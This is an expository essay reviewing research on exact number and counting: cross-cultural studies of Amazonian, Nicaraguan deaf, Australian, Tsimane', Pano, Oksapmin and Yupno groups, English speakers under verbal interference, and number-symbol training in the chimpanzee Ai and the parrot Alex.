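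Experiments with American children suggest that the counting system, not number vocabulary as such, is important for matching sets exactly. *Counting and the ontogenetic origins of exact equality* (Schneider, Brockbank and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which children aged three to five did matching tasks like the Amazonian ones. Knowing what a few number words meant was not enough. The children who matched sets exactly tended to be those who understood how to use counting to produce a set of a given size, and even they sometimes failed. The Mundurukú results agree with this, since people there had a word for "five" but used it loosely.

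The children's results also narrow what Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi can claim about concepts. A child who understands exact equality but hasn't mastered counting has an important part of the concept of exact number. She may still lack a way to represent a particular large number, such as fourteen, and remember it when moving from one place to another.

### A system with exactly twenty terms

The Awetý have a complete counting system with a definite end, and their number words describe counting on the hands and feet. "Two" is a pair, "three" is a pair without a side, and "four" is "pair pair". At five, the hand is complete. At six, the count moves to the other hand, and the expression includes a word for crossing a river. Ten completes the hands, eleven starts on the toes, and twenty means that the feet are complete. People also used their bodies to count during the experiments, matching the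 objects to their fingers and then looking at their feet for anything above ten.

da Silva Sinha and colleagues gave their twelve Awetý participants 13 tasks: one comparison of dot clouds, eight tasks with exact numbers that people could answer without speaking, and four with spoken answers. The twelve speakers of Brazilian Portuguese did the dot comparison and six of the non-verbal tasks. All the exact tasks used numbers from 1 to 20.

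| Task | Awetý | Brazilian Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Match a row of blocks, sizes in random order | 96.3% | 98.3% |
| Match scattered blocks | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Lay out one block for each knock, random order | 87.5% | 93.2% |
| Subtract and point to the answer | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Hand over the number of blocks that the researcher names | 97.3% | not tested |
| Say how many oranges are in a picture | 95.0% | not tested |
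| Say how many knocks there were | 86.4% | not tested |

The Awetý did not get these scores by estimating. Their Weber fractions in the dot task averaged 0.24. Someone with that Weber fraction who always got sets of one to four objects right and estimated the larger ones would be exactly right on only about a third of the sets from 1 to 20. Most of the Awetý participants' mistakes were off by one. The lowest average in the table is largely due to one person, who got 45 percent right. Without that person, it rises to about 90 percent.

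The comparison between the two groups is less conclusive. The Awetý scored slightly lower on average on all six exact tasks that both groups did. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with twelve people in each group, only a large difference would have been. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better the results fit a real difference than no difference. For the three tasks with the widest gaps, the factors were between 1.2 and 2.2, and statisticians usually regard anything between a third and three as inconclusive. So the study shows that the Awetý are accurate up to 20, but not that they are as accurate as the Portuguese speakers.

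The study also can't show that the participants' accuracy comes from the Awetý number words, because every participant spoke at least one other language. The younger ones spoke some Portuguese, which has number words for any quantity, and some participants spoke Kamaiurá, another local language whose number words stop at 20. Everyone answered in Awetý throughout, but nobody can know which words they used in their heads. The researchers also did not test any number above 20. All the participants said that counting further in Awetý was impossible, so sets of 21 or more would have shown whether they start to estimate where the Awetý number words end.

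### Deaf adults in a society that counts

Some deaf adults in Nicaragua have the opposite combination. They live among people who use prices, clocks and calendars, but they grew up without number words. Their hearing families knew no sign language, and they had no contact with other deaf people, so they communicated at home with gestures they invented, which linguists call homesign.

Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues tested four of these adults for *Number without a language model* (2011). All four had paid jobs and held up fingers to communicate quantities. But for sets of more than three, they often held up the wrong number of fingers. They also made mistakes when matching one set of objects to another, though their answers were usually close to correct. Nicaraguans who could hear but had never been to school did not have this difficulty.

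This is strong evidence against the view that people estimate only because their society has no use for exact numbers, because these four adults had good reason to care whether they received seven banknotes or eight. They also always had ten fingers to count on and already used them to communicate about number, yet they did not develop a reliable way to count with them. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues mention this result to explain why Awetý finger counting is an achievement and does not come naturally to everyone.

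However, homesigners lack regular access to any established language, not just number words, which could affect their memory or their understanding of the task. Deaf people who use Nicaraguan Sign Language provide a better comparison. This language arose after new schools brought deaf children together in the late 1970s, and some of its users never learned a count list.

Flaherty and Senghas (2011), in *Numerosity and number signs in deaf Nicaraguan adults*, gave 11 matching and counting tasks to 30 deaf and 10 hearing people. They found that people needed a memorised sequence of number symbols to keep track of exact quantities, and that living in a society that uses numbers was not enough. Even an unconventional set of signs that showed the quantity with the fingers was sufficient.

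They also found that people could acquire this ability as adults, which is evidence against a fixed limit on people who did not learn to count as children. Signers who learned to count may also have had more schooling or a richer social life than those who didn't, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of learning to count. But the two groups of signers are much more alike than Nicaraguans and the Pirahã are.

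### English speakers who can't use their number words

The most direct way to separate language from culture is to change only one of them. Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012) did this in *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*. They had 35 people from MIT and the surrounding community do the Pirahã matching tasks, with sets of 4 to 12, while listening to radio news on headphones and repeating every word aloud, which makes it very hard to count silently.

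| Task | English speakers, correct | Spread | Pirahã, correct | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain row | 91% | 0.03 | 96% | 0.02 |
| Uneven row | 97% | 0.02 | 89% | 0.03 |
| Row at right angles | 86% | 0.04 | 39% | 0.16 |
| Hidden row | 84% | 0.08 | 43% | 0.15 |
| Spools in a cup | 54% | 0.14 | 32% | 0.21 |

The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the answers divided by their average. How it changes with the size of the set suggests what people were doing. If they estimate, the spread stays the same. If they count but occasionally skip an item or count one twice, the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the size of the set, so a set four times as large has half the spread. If they use an improvised method that works well for small sets but breaks down for large ones, the spread increases.

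In the cup task, the spread stayed flat in both groups, and Frank and colleagues conclude that the English speakers had resorted to estimating. In three of the four other tasks, the English speakers' spread increased with the size of the set. Without their number words, they still had practice in finding ways to be exact. Some said afterwards that they had mentally split hidden rows into small groups, or had tried to match the spools one by one when the row pointed away from them. These methods worked well, which explains why the two groups differ so much in the middle of the table.

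Even in the cup task, they may not have relied on estimation alone. With a spread of 0.14, pure estimation would give the right answer in about 38 percent of trials, well below the 54 percent they achieved. Perhaps some people estimated much more precisely than others, or some managed to count despite the news, as a few said they had tried to do.

A second experiment with 15 people tested when the number words are needed. Participants were right 66 percent of the time when they repeated the news only while the spools went into the cup, 87 percent when they repeated it only while laying out their balloons, and 53 percent when they repeated it at both stages. So repeating the news interfered most while people were taking in the number. Once they had stored it as a word, they could usually use it even while saying something else.

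Repeating the news is also tiring, and any demanding task might have had the same effect. Earlier studies disagreed about this. Logie and Baddeley found in 1987 that people made many more counting errors while repeating the word "the" than while tapping a finger, but Trick found in 2005 that a more complicated tapping task also caused substantial trouble.

The third experiment therefore compared two kinds of interference that were equally hard for each person. Twenty-four Stanford students searched for a letter L among Ts while remembering either a string of consonants or a series of positions in a grid. The researchers adjusted the length of each series until both disturbed that student's search equally. The students then watched dots flash one after another and pressed a key to produce the same number.

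The students were right 86 percent of the time when they were remembering positions and 72 percent when they were remembering consonants. The relative spread of their answers fell as the sets grew when they were remembering positions, as it does when people count, but stayed flat when they were remembering consonants. This makes it unlikely that mental effort in general explains the difference, at least for students who count in words.

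The people in Boston had used exact numbers since childhood and surely still had the concept of seven during the news broadcast, yet their answers in the cup task had the same pattern as those of the Pirahã. A pattern of estimation, in Boston or in the Amazon, therefore shows that a person has no working method of keeping track of the number at that moment, but not that she lacks the concept of exact number. The experiments don't establish whether people would develop the concept without number words, because every participant had grown up with them.

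### Australian children who matched English speakers

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Numerical thought with and without words* (Butterworth, Reeve and colleagues, 2008), the original study in which Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa children did as well as English speakers from Melbourne. The Northern Territory children were four to seven years old, and the Melbourne children were four or five. The tasks were remembering the number of objects, matching objects to sounds, adding, and sharing things out. Age affected scores much more than language did. Butterworth and his colleagues inferred that children don't need number words to develop concepts of exact number.

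Frank and colleagues reply that the English-speaking children did too badly for the comparison to mean much. The children solved fewer than half of the simplest addition problems, such as three plus one, and only about a fifth of problems like five plus three. In two of three tasks, their errors looked like estimation errors. They may have known the count list, but they were not using it to find the answers, and some may not have understood what to do. If neither group used exact numbers, equal scores are weak evidence about whether exact numbers require words. Anindilyakwa also has a number system built on five, although its speakers rarely use it.

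This reply seems right about the equal scores. It is also a useful reminder that the comparison group can be the weak part of a study, since most discussion of cross-cultural experiments focuses on whether the less familiar group understood the task.

The reply is less effective against the finding that the Northern Territory children used spatial strategies. A child who remembers that there were counters in the four corners of a mat and one in the middle can put back exactly five without having a word for five. The English speakers in Boston used a similar strategy when they split a hidden row into groups. Frank and colleagues argue that if language were unimportant, adults should have stayed exact while repeating the news, and in the cup task they did not. But in that task the spools also disappear one by one, leaving no pattern to remember. The results are therefore consistent with Butterworth's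 view that space can sometimes take the place of language, and count only against the stronger view that exact numbers need no support of any kind.

### Words, fingers and other codes

All this evidence best fits the claim that people need some kind of code to represent an exact number above about four once they can no longer pair the objects directly. The code can be external, like a tally or a remembered arrangement, or it can be a sequence rehearsed until it is automatic, and it doesn't have to be speech. Edward Gibson, who co-wrote the Tsimane' pebble study, says in a press release on Medical Xpress (2022) that people could use their fingers, as long as they have "some kind of independent representation of the numbers". Young gives the example of an abacus, on which patterns of beads can stand for very large numbers without any words.

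Whole communities have used such codes. In *The Cultural Origins of Symbolic Number*, O'Shaughnessy, Gibson and Piantadosi describe a tally from the Torres Strait Islands, between Australia and New Guinea, that used 19 places on the body, running from one little finger to the other. The same people had a spoken count based on two, but when they tallied, they named the places on the body instead of saying number words.

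Having fingers is not enough, though, as the homesigners show. People can use their fingers as a code only once they have learned a fixed routine for counting with them. Language is probably the most common way to learn such a routine, since most children practise it by reciting number words. This may be why number words predict exactness so well among the Tsimane', even if something other than words could also make exactness possible.

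The claim risks becoming true by definition if every method of keeping an exact number in mind counts as a code. To make it worth testing, researchers have to specify the code in advance and predict when it will fail. The Stanford experiment did this for English number words, which failed when people had to remember letters but held up when they had to remember positions. People who count on their fingers should instead have more trouble when their hands are busy.

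The Awetý could provide another test. Older Awetý speakers know little or no Portuguese, and neither Awetý nor Kamaiurá would help them count beyond 20. If exactness depends on number words, they should begin to estimate at 21. But they already count on the body, and some have used knotted strings to work out the length of a fishing trip. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues mention that people in Papua New Guinea who count on body parts sometimes continue on a second person when they run out of body parts on the first. If any rehearsed code is enough for exactness, an Awetý speaker with a string, or a second person's body to continue the count, should be able to match 25 blocks exactly without a word for 25.

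## Attempts to teach counting, and number systems that communities borrowed or built

If adults estimate because they have no way to count, then teaching them to count should make their answers exact. Around 1980, a group of Pirahã adults asked Daniel and Keren Everett for such lessons. They said they did not understand trade beyond simple barter and wanted to be able to tell when someone was cheating them. The Everetts began evening classes, and their three children, aged nine, six and three, worked alongside the adults.

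Daniel Everett (2005) reports in *Cultural Constraints on Grammar and Cognition in Pirahã* that his wife tried every evening for eight months to teach Pirahã men and women to count to ten in Portuguese. They came eagerly, without being called, but none learned to count to ten or to add one and one reliably, and their occasional right answers seemed random. Eventually the villagers decided they could not learn the material, and the classes ended.

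### Four accounts of the same lessons

Journalists who wrote about Everett's work in 2005 and 2006 gave slightly different accounts. Bower (2005) adds in *The Pirahã Challenge* that about 30 people came regularly. Lessmoellmann interviewed Everett for *Don't Count on It*, an article in a popular science magazine, and the NZ Herald carried a report from the British newspaper *The Independent*.

| Account | Length of the lessons | What the adults learned |
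|---|---|---|
| Everett | Eight months | Nobody could count to ten or reliably add one and one |
| Bower | "The next few months" | Nobody could count to ten or add one and one |
| Lessmoellmann | Two months | Not a single number, though people could perhaps repeat the words |
| NZ Herald | Eight months | "Only a few" could get from one to nine |

The results in the last column may not conflict as much as they seem to. American two-year-olds can recite numbers without knowing what they mean, and a few Pirahã adults may have reached the same stage. If so, they could have recited the numbers from one to nine without learning to use any of them. The two reported lengths of the lessons are harder to reconcile. Eight months is probably right, since it appears in the only account Everett wrote himself, but he wrote it 25 years after the lessons. None of the accounts includes a test or any individual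 pupil's results.

Everett also told Lessmoellmann that some children learned the numbers when counting beads, which the Pirahã are used to stringing, but that adults could not count the beads from one to nine. He mentioned a boy of about 11 whom the others shunned after he learned to count.

If these children really could count, growing up with Pirahã as a first language does not prevent a person from learning exact numbers. But Everett does not say how many children learned, how high they could count or how he checked. A child who recites numbers while touching beads may understand no more than the adults did. Everett's description of the lessons, published a year earlier, does not mention any children who learned to count.

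### Why the adults may have failed

Everett thinks that the adults did not want to count. He compares this with their attitude to Portuguese. They often ask what things are called in Portuguese but treat the answers as a game. One girl came back to the village from a long hospital stay in the city speaking good Portuguese, but she soon stopped using it. People also disliked the idea that a question could have one correct answer. When the Everetts suggested this in class, their pupils tended to change the subject or become irritated.

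This explanation is hard to reconcile with months of voluntary attendance, although people may have come for other reasons. Everett also ran literacy classes, which ended when the pupils read a word aloud together, laughed, and realised that it was a word of their own language. They told him "We don't write our language", and said they had been coming because it was fun to be together and he made popcorn. The separate counting classes may have had the same appeal. Adults who did learn something may also have had a reason to hide it, given that the boy was shunned.

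The adults may also have found counting of little use. When a Pirahã man sold Brazil nuts to a riverboat trader, he pointed at goods until the trader said he had been paid in full. Traders always claimed that their customers had overspent, which kept the customers permanently in debt. A man who could count to ten still would not have known what a sack of nuts was worth, and would have had little power to argue. The Pirahã already judged traders' honesty by how much they got for their nuts, and their judgments always matched Everett's own.

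At home, counting was even less useful. A mother knew her children by name and face, so she could tell if one was missing. People boarding a canoe relied on someone to speak up when it was about to sink, rather than working out how many more would fit.

The teaching itself could also have been at fault. The pupils had to learn ten new words in a language they spoke very poorly, and the way the lessons dealt with right and wrong answers was foreign to them. Age may also have mattered, since Everett says the children did better. But the deaf Nicaraguans who learned to count as adults show that people do not generally lose the ability to learn exact numbers when they grow up.

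In her later lessons at Xagiopai, Keren Everett, by then Keren Madora, taught with number words she had made up in Pirahã. According to Caleb Everett, nobody had introduced number words into the language before. Madora recalls that the words helped her pupils. If so, the earlier lessons may have failed partly because they were in Portuguese.

However, the people who learned her words may already have been the most interested or the best at the exercises. Nobody used the words when Frank's team gave a naming task there, so at most her pupils gained a tool for use in class.

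These reports cannot show which explanation is right because the possible causes were all present at once. The pupils in the first classes were adults, learned in a foreign language, had little use for the skill and belonged to a community that resisted outside knowledge. A better test, which nobody seems to have run, would give adults and children the same lessons, half in Pirahã and half in Portuguese. It would also teach them something unrelated to number, such as the names of unfamiliar objects. If adults learned the names but not the numbers, a general lack of interest would be a poor explanation for their failure with numbers.

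The opportunity may be disappearing. *The Grammar of Happiness*, a 2012 documentary about Daniel Everett's work, reported that a new school was teaching the Pirahã Portuguese and mathematics. Nobody appears to have published test results from the school. Everett writes on his website that the culture is under more pressure to change than at any time since 1918, and that government officials want to help people collect their retirement payments. Regular cash would give adults a better reason to count than trade with the riverboats did.

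### Late learners go through the same stages

Children provide much better evidence about how people learn to count, because psychologists have tested them in a standard way. In the give-a-number task, or give-N, an experimenter asks a child for a certain number of objects. The results show which number words the child understands, regardless of how many she can recite. Psychologists use the task to track the stages described earlier, in which children learn the first three or four number words one by one and then grasp how counting works.

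Most children in industrialised countries go through these stages between the ages of two and four, so the order could be due to their immaturity. In *Children's learning of number words in an indigenous farming-foraging group* (2014), Piantadosi, Jara-Ettinger and Gibson tested whether older beginners go through them in the same order. They gave the task to 92 Tsimane' children aged 3 to 12. Each child saw eight coins on a sheet of paper and was asked to move a given number of them, from one to eight, to another sheet. One six-year-old girl moved one coin and two coins correctly, but moved four when asked for three, six when asked for five and five when asked for six. She understood "one" and "two", and knew the other words meant more than two.

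Children who start learning to count later could have learned differently. If immaturity holds young children back, older ones might grasp how counting works after learning only one or two number words. If children grasp this when a set has too many items to keep track of at once, older ones, who have more memory, might first learn "five" and "six" one at a time too. Without parents and toys drilling the numbers in order, they might also learn the words in any order.

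The Tsimane' children went through the usual stages of learning number words, about two to six years later than children in the United States, Russia and Japan. The researchers could assign 76 percent of the children to one of these stages. When they shuffled the answers to each number word among the children, which removed any pattern within a child's answers, only 32 percent of the shuffled sets fitted a stage. Children got a number right after failing on the one below it only 9 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in the shuffled data.

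The evidence for separate early stages is weaker. Among children who had not yet mastered counting, 69 percent fitted a stage, but so did 54 percent of the shuffled sets. Each child also tried each number only once, so a single mistake could change the result. Still, very few children seemed to stop at five, and none at six. This suggests that the difficulty beyond three or four comes from the task of learning numbers rather than from being three years old.

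Learners can overcome this difficulty. In the published results, 22 children made at most one mistake in the task. All of them had been to school for at least a year, but this does not prove that school taught them to count, because every child over six in the study had been to school.

### Reciting, understanding and schooling

*Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* examined why Tsimane' children learn to count so late. The children might have been too shy to say numbers to a stranger, especially with other villagers crowding round to watch and sometimes shouting out answers, so the researchers first asked 100 children to list things like friends, vegetables or body parts. Of the 34 who recited no numbers beyond the three the experimenter had said first, 26 were willing to list other things, so most of them were silent about numbers because they did not know the words.

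The researchers left out the 11 children who seemed shy and compared how far the others could recite the number words with how many tokens they could move on request. Those who could move up to four tokens correctly typically recited to about 15. They knew more than enough words to count out five or six tokens but had not yet learned to use them that way. A lack of number words may have held back children at an earlier stage, many of whom knew hardly any.

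Only 17 percent of the children without schooling recited past three, while several with two or more years of school reached 19 or beyond. Yet many unschooled children could hand over one or two tokens correctly, so they had learned the smallest numbers from family or friends. Another study found that Tsimane' parents speak to their young children for less than a minute per daylight hour, about a sixth as much as working-class parents in Boston, so children have few chances to hear an adult count.

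The researchers conclude that schooling matters most, because children's scores rose clearly at about age seven, when many had recently started school. Their figures support this better for reciting than for understanding. When they considered age and schooling together, each year of school added a little over one word to the list a child could recite. In the token task, a year of school added only about a quarter of a number, which was barely statistically significant, while a year of age added 0.8. Older children may have learned from trade or from other children as well as from teachers.

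Many Tsimane' adults who never went to school can count fully, so school is not the only way to learn. The age at which they learned is unknown, but some were probably older than the children in these studies.

The Tsimane' results suggest that the Pirahã lessons may have ended before most learners of any age would have passed a test. After half a year of school, the typical Tsimane' child could recite only as far as six, and most children with a year or less could not reliably move four tokens. Even American children usually need one or two years to get from understanding "one" to counting out any set. If a few Pirahã adults could recite to nine after eight months of evening classes but could not yet use the numbers, they were not obviously doing worse. However, adults might be expected to learn faster than children, and months of evening classes are not equivalent to months of school.

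The Tsimane' study also makes the use of Portuguese less convincing as an explanation on its own. Although only 4 percent of the children spoke Spanish well, 59 percent were better at reciting numbers in Spanish than in Tsimane', probably because their teachers had taught them the Spanish words. Children who regularly practise a foreign list at school can evidently learn it without great difficulty.

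### Improvised numbers in Pano languages

Many Amazonian communities have recently needed larger numbers for money and trade, and some have made up expressions for them. In *Making up numbers in Pano languages*, Zariquiey, Núñez and colleagues (2025) studied seven closely related languages, known as Headwaters Pano, spoken mainly along the Yurua and Purus rivers. The researchers spent two weeks in the Peruvian city of Pucallpa with 15 speakers, showing them pebbles and sticks and asking them to name the quantities.

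These languages have settled words only for about "one" and "two". The word for "one" probably once meant a very small quantity separated from a larger group, and it can still mean "a few". The word for "two" comes from an expression meaning "with another body". Zariquiey and colleagues compare these words to the English "single" and "pair", which refer to exact quantities but aren't used to count. A true numeral belongs to a list that people recite in a fixed order.

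For larger quantities, speakers combined these words with words for parts of the body. "Three" was usually "two and one", and "five" was usually "hand". Beyond five, answers varied widely between people, and the same person often gave more than one. The researchers recorded eight acceptable forms of "seven", all built from "hand" and "two" with different optional additions. Speakers of Hunikuin also had a series in which six was "one hand and a head" and seven was "one hand and the back of a head".

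Some of the expressions did not match the quantities they were used for. One Mastanawa phrase for "eight" literally means "one hand and one hand and two", which makes twelve if a hand is five. When three Hunikuin speakers named the quantity three, one held up four fingers, another two and another three. People rarely used the expressions outside the interviews. When they described how to make medicines, food or tools, they switched to Spanish numbers, even for quantities as small as one or two.

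A dictionary of Sharanawa lists number words up to twenty and says that most speakers use them. But speakers had told the researchers on earlier visits that they had no words above two or three and used Spanish instead. They produced the longer expressions when someone asked for them, so an outsider could easily overlook their use of Spanish.

People could thus invent a phrase for seven, but a phrase that others do not share is of little use. If every speaker builds "seven" differently, a child cannot learn the numbers as a list, and a trader cannot be sure what the other person means. Awetý number expressions also describe hands and feet, but da Silva Sinha and colleagues show that Awetý speakers share the same twenty expressions and use them accurately.

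The Pano study gives little evidence about what its participants could think. Someone who calls seven pebbles "hand and two" has probably counted them, and she may have done so in Spanish. The study included no matching tests, so it cannot show whether people who use only the improvised expressions would match quantities exactly. It does show how a number system might begin among people who already have another to rely on.

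Number words can also come from everyday objects. Zariquiey and colleagues describe research by the linguist Patience Epps on the Nadahup languages of the north-west Amazon. In these languages, an expression for two means "eye-quantity", and an expression for three refers to a rubber-tree seed, because the seeds come in threes. This method helps until the numbers get too large for any familiar object to match.

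### A borrowed decimal system

Shipibo-Konibo belongs to the same language family as the Headwaters languages, but it has a complete decimal system. Its speakers kept their own words for one and two and borrowed the rest from Quechua, an indigenous language of the Andes, probably in the first half of the eighteenth century. They combine tens, hundreds and thousands much as Spanish speakers do, and use a Spanish word only for a million. People of all ages use the system, and schools have helped spread it to children.

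Speakers of two other Pano languages, Kakataibo and Iskonawa, later adopted some or all of the borrowed words, and Amahuaca, one of the Headwaters languages, got its word for three in the same way.

This is strong evidence that a Pano language does not prevent its speakers from learning to count. The people who first borrowed the Quechua numbers had grown up with a language much like those of their neighbours, and their descendants now count into the thousands. Daniel Everett makes the same argument in his interview with Lessmoellmann. Speakers of many Australian languages borrowed number words as their way of life changed, so people without such words can learn them.

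This history doesn't show who did the learning. Borrowing can take generations, and perhaps the first adults who traded with Quechua speakers knew only a few words while their children became fluent. The history is therefore evidence against a fixed limit on a people, but not necessarily against an age after which learning becomes very hard. Borrowing also depends on a community wanting the words. Caleb Everett points out that most peoples with small number systems, unlike the Pirahã, have adopted words from other languages.

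### New arithmetic after money arrived

The Oksapmin of Papua New Guinea already had a way to count, but money changed how they used it. The psychologist Geoffrey Saxe began studying them in the late 1970s. They count along 27 points of the body, from the thumb of one hand, up the arm and over the head, to the little finger of the other hand. The elbow is 8, the biceps 9, the shoulder 10 and the nose 14. Traditionally they counted things this way, but they exchanged goods directly and rarely needed to add. Then some men began earning wages on plantations, and trade stores opened nearby.

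Saxe gave simple addition problems to adults with different amounts of experience with money. A person adding nine and seven with coins on the table can count them all. Without coins, she can start at the biceps, which stands for 9, and continue along the body, but she needs to know when she has gone seven steps. People with little experience with money often lost track of those steps.

Those with more experience solved this by counting the second number along the same stretch of body. To add seven to nine, they called the shoulder "thumb", the neck "index finger" and so on, until they reached "forearm", the name for seven. By then they were at the ear on the far side of the head, which is 16. Some store owners used a quicker method that treated the shoulder, which is ten, as a stopping point. They took one from the seven to turn nine into ten, then added the remaining six.

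Oksapmin adults therefore developed a new exact procedure without lessons, once they had a regular use for it. This supports the idea that the Pirahã had too little reason to persist, but the Oksapmin were extending a count they had known since childhood, while the Pirahã had to start with the first number word. The comparison among the Oksapmin is also imperfect, because people who were good with numbers may have been more likely to open a store.

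### Counting without a number line

People who can count may still lack tools that seem to go naturally with counting, such as the number line. A number line gives each number a place and uses distance to show how far apart the numbers are. Researchers test for it by showing people a line with 1 at one end and 10 at the other and asking where the numbers in between belong.

On a line from 1 to 10, educated adults space the numbers roughly evenly, which puts 3 about 22 percent of the way along. Young children give more room to small numbers. If they follow a logarithmic scale, 3 goes at about 48 percent (log 3 / log 10). *More linear than log?*, a study of preschool children, notes that the Mundurukú placed sets of dots in much the same way as American preschoolers. Some psychologists have concluded that everyone is born with a logarithmic number line, which education makes linear.

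*Money counts*, a study of how people represent prices and plain numbers, reports that Mundurukú participants spaced the number words of their own language logarithmically, whether or not they had been to school. But those with more years of education spaced Portuguese number words evenly. They seem to have learned the even scale along with the Portuguese words and not applied it to the Mundurukú ones.

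Núñez, Cooperrider and Wassmann (2012), in *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group*, doubt that everyone starts out with a number line. They worked with the Yupno of Papua New Guinea, who have exact number words beyond twenty but no tools for precise measurement. To check that participants understood the numbers one to ten, the researchers first asked them to take a given number of fruits from a pile. Fourteen adults with little or no schooling passed, answering 96 percent correctly.

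The same adults had great trouble with the line. The researchers described it as a path, showed them that 1 belonged at the left end and 10 at the right, and asked them to point to each in turn. Ten of the 14 could not do this reliably in at least one of the three formats used, which were spoken words, dots and tones. Showing people that 5 belonged in the middle did not help.

When the unschooled adults did get the ends right, they mostly ignored the space between them. They typically put 1 at the left end, 2 close to the right end, and every number from 3 to 10 at the right end. Six Yupno adults with at least eight years of schooling used the whole line, though they still favoured the ends somewhat. Like the unschooled Yupno, some of the Mundurukú had pointed mainly to the ends, in 13 of 35 runs through the task.

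The unschooled Yupno may have misunderstood what the researchers wanted. Sorting things into "few" and "many" is a sensible response to being shown two places and handed things to put there. The instructions gave them no reason to think that a number like 4 needed its own place, but a person who already thought of numbers as points on a line would probably have given it one anyway. The result is therefore good evidence, though from a small group, that people can know exact numbers without thinking of them this way.

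History supports this interpretation. Núñez and colleagues report that none of the roughly 500,000 known Babylonian clay tablets shows a number line, though some contain advanced arithmetic. The first clear examples date from the seventeenth century, in the work of the mathematicians John Napier and John Wallis. So for a very long time, people skilled in arithmetic worked without the number line, which children now learn in their first years at school.

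Counting can also be limited to certain uses. The Awetý are exact with blocks and knocks up to twenty, but da Silva Sinha and colleagues report no evidence that they count stretches of time with number words. They have no words for weeks or months, and describe time through events such as the sun's movements and the start of the dry season. A researcher who asked only about dates would greatly underestimate what they can do with numbers.

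Some of these tools also take much more effort to learn than others. Núñez and colleagues think that, with good teaching, people could learn the basics of the number line in hours or even minutes. Most children take years to learn to count, even when the people around them count every day.

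## Animals trained to use number symbols

Once children understand the first three or four number words, they soon work out what the rest of their count list means. Most of the animals that have practised with number symbols for years have never done this. They show that a conceptual limit can remain even after a learner has been given symbols for numbers.

### Ai learns her numerals one at a time

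Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University began working with Ai, a female chimpanzee, in 1978. *Use of numbers by a chimpanzee* (1985) reports that at the age of five she could name the number, colour and object in 300 kinds of display, with up to six items in each. Shown five red pencils, for example, she pressed keys for "red", "pencil" and "5". Her teachers later added larger numerals one at a time, until she could use 1 to 9.

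Ai did not learn the later numerals any faster than the earlier ones. In *Inside Dr. Pepperberg's Lab*, the psychologist Irene Pepperberg cites her as an example of a general pattern in which animals take as long to learn large numbers as small ones. If Ai had understood that each numeral means one more than the last, she should have learned new ones very quickly. Her mistakes also suggest that she did not understand this. At each stage of training, she did better with the highest numeral she had been given than with the one below it, so the top numeral may have meant something like "as many as there ever are" to her.

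Ai was right about 89 percent of the time with one to nine dots, but a later experiment in the same laboratory suggests that she was not counting. Ai and four graduate students saw dots on a screen, either until they answered or for only a tenth of a second. Above four dots, the students took longer with each extra dot, as people do when they count, even if the dots had already vanished. When Ai looked only once, she took about 0.6 seconds whatever the number. She often turned her head to look again at larger sets, which explains most of the extra time she needed for them. But with up to eight dots, being able to look again did not make her more accurate.

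Ai seems to have been estimating unusually precisely. Under the bell-curve model, someone who always gets one to four dots right and estimates the rest needs a Weber fraction of about 0.06 to reach 89 percent, half the 0.12 of the French adults who did the Mundurukú tasks. Years of practice had probably sharpened Ai's estimates. An animal can therefore come close to exact answers without an exact method, so a high score alone doesn't show that it has the concept.

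Ai also knew how many items each numeral stood for without knowing the numerals' order. Tomonaga, Matsuzawa and Itakura (1993), in *Teaching Ordinals to a Cardinal-Trained Chimpanzee*, report that when they first let her touch several numerals one after another, she did so almost at random. They then rewarded her for putting pairs in the right order. Once she had learned all 36 possible pairs, she could order three, four or five numerals without further training.

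The random start is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ai could not yet have known that her teachers wanted the numerals in ascending order. *Processing of ordinality and transitivity by chimps Pan troglodytes* (Boysen, 1993) reports a better test with three chimpanzees that had experience with numbers. At first only one of them showed any knowledge of numerical order. After more training, two of the three were right on the first trial with every new pair, including pairs of numbers left out of the training. So chimpanzees can sometimes work out an order they have not been taught, once they know what the task is.

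Ai learned to use zero for an empty screen and to put it first in a sequence, but what she learned in one task carried over only partly to the next. She confused zero with 1 more than with any other numeral. During training, her use of zero gradually moved down the number scale towards its proper place, as if it meant a small amount at first and a smaller one later.

### What children have that Ai lacked

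Ai learned her first few numerals in a similar way to children, who also learn "one", "two" and "three" separately, with gaps of about nine months and five months according to Pepperberg. After "four", children, unlike Ai, no longer need a separate lesson for each word. Carey argues that this is because they have already memorised the count list and can work out the rest from its order. Even if children learn counting as a procedure and not through a sudden insight, as the Tsimane' results suggest, the procedure works for every word on the list at once.

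On Carey's account, learners use an ordered list to work out what numerals mean. Pepperberg (2020), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, points out that neither Ai nor Sheba, a chimpanzee who learned numerals in the United States, knew such a list when they were learning the meanings. Ai learned the order only later, as a separate task. The way people taught her could therefore explain her slow progress.

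### Alex and the words "seven" and "eight"

Pepperberg studied Alex, a grey parrot who answered questions in spoken English. Alex learned the number words "three" and "four" first, then "two" and "five", then "six" and "one". He later learned to name plastic numerals from 1 to 6, with no objects on the table to show what they stood for. When Pepperberg asked which colour of numeral was bigger or smaller, he answered correctly without any training in the numerals' order. *Nonhuman and Nonhuman-Human Communication* contrasts this with the hundreds of training trials that apes and monkeys needed.

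But Alex, like Ai, was slow to learn new number words. Pepperberg wondered whether he was slow to understand them or only slow to say them, since a parrot has to coordinate its windpipe, tongue and beak for every English sound. She and Susan Carey designed an experiment to find out (*Grey parrot number acquisition*, 2012).

Alex first spent almost a year learning to say "seven" and "eight" when he saw the plastic numerals, again with no sets of objects. According to a column on the website of the bird-food company Lafeber, he could say "eight" almost at once and spent nearly all that time learning to pronounce "seven". He then took about two months to learn that 7 is bigger than 6 and that 8 is bigger than 7. He hadn't been taught the exact values of the new numerals, which could have meant ten and twenty. Yet the first time he saw sets of seven and eight objects, he used the right words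 for them.

What had looked like slow learning of numbers was therefore mostly slow learning of speech. The same problem may affect the other animal studies, where nobody has as carefully separated understanding a number from the skill needed to express it.

It is harder to say whether Alex reasoned like a child. He had two unused words for anything larger than six, so he could have simply estimated, giving the lower word to a set that looked slightly bigger than six and the higher word to one that looked bigger still. In an earlier study of addition, Alex fell back on his highest number word when he was rushed. When he had only two or three seconds to look at five objects under one cup and none under another, he always said "six", which was then the largest number he knew. With 10 to 15 seconds he always said "five", so he probably counted when he had time.

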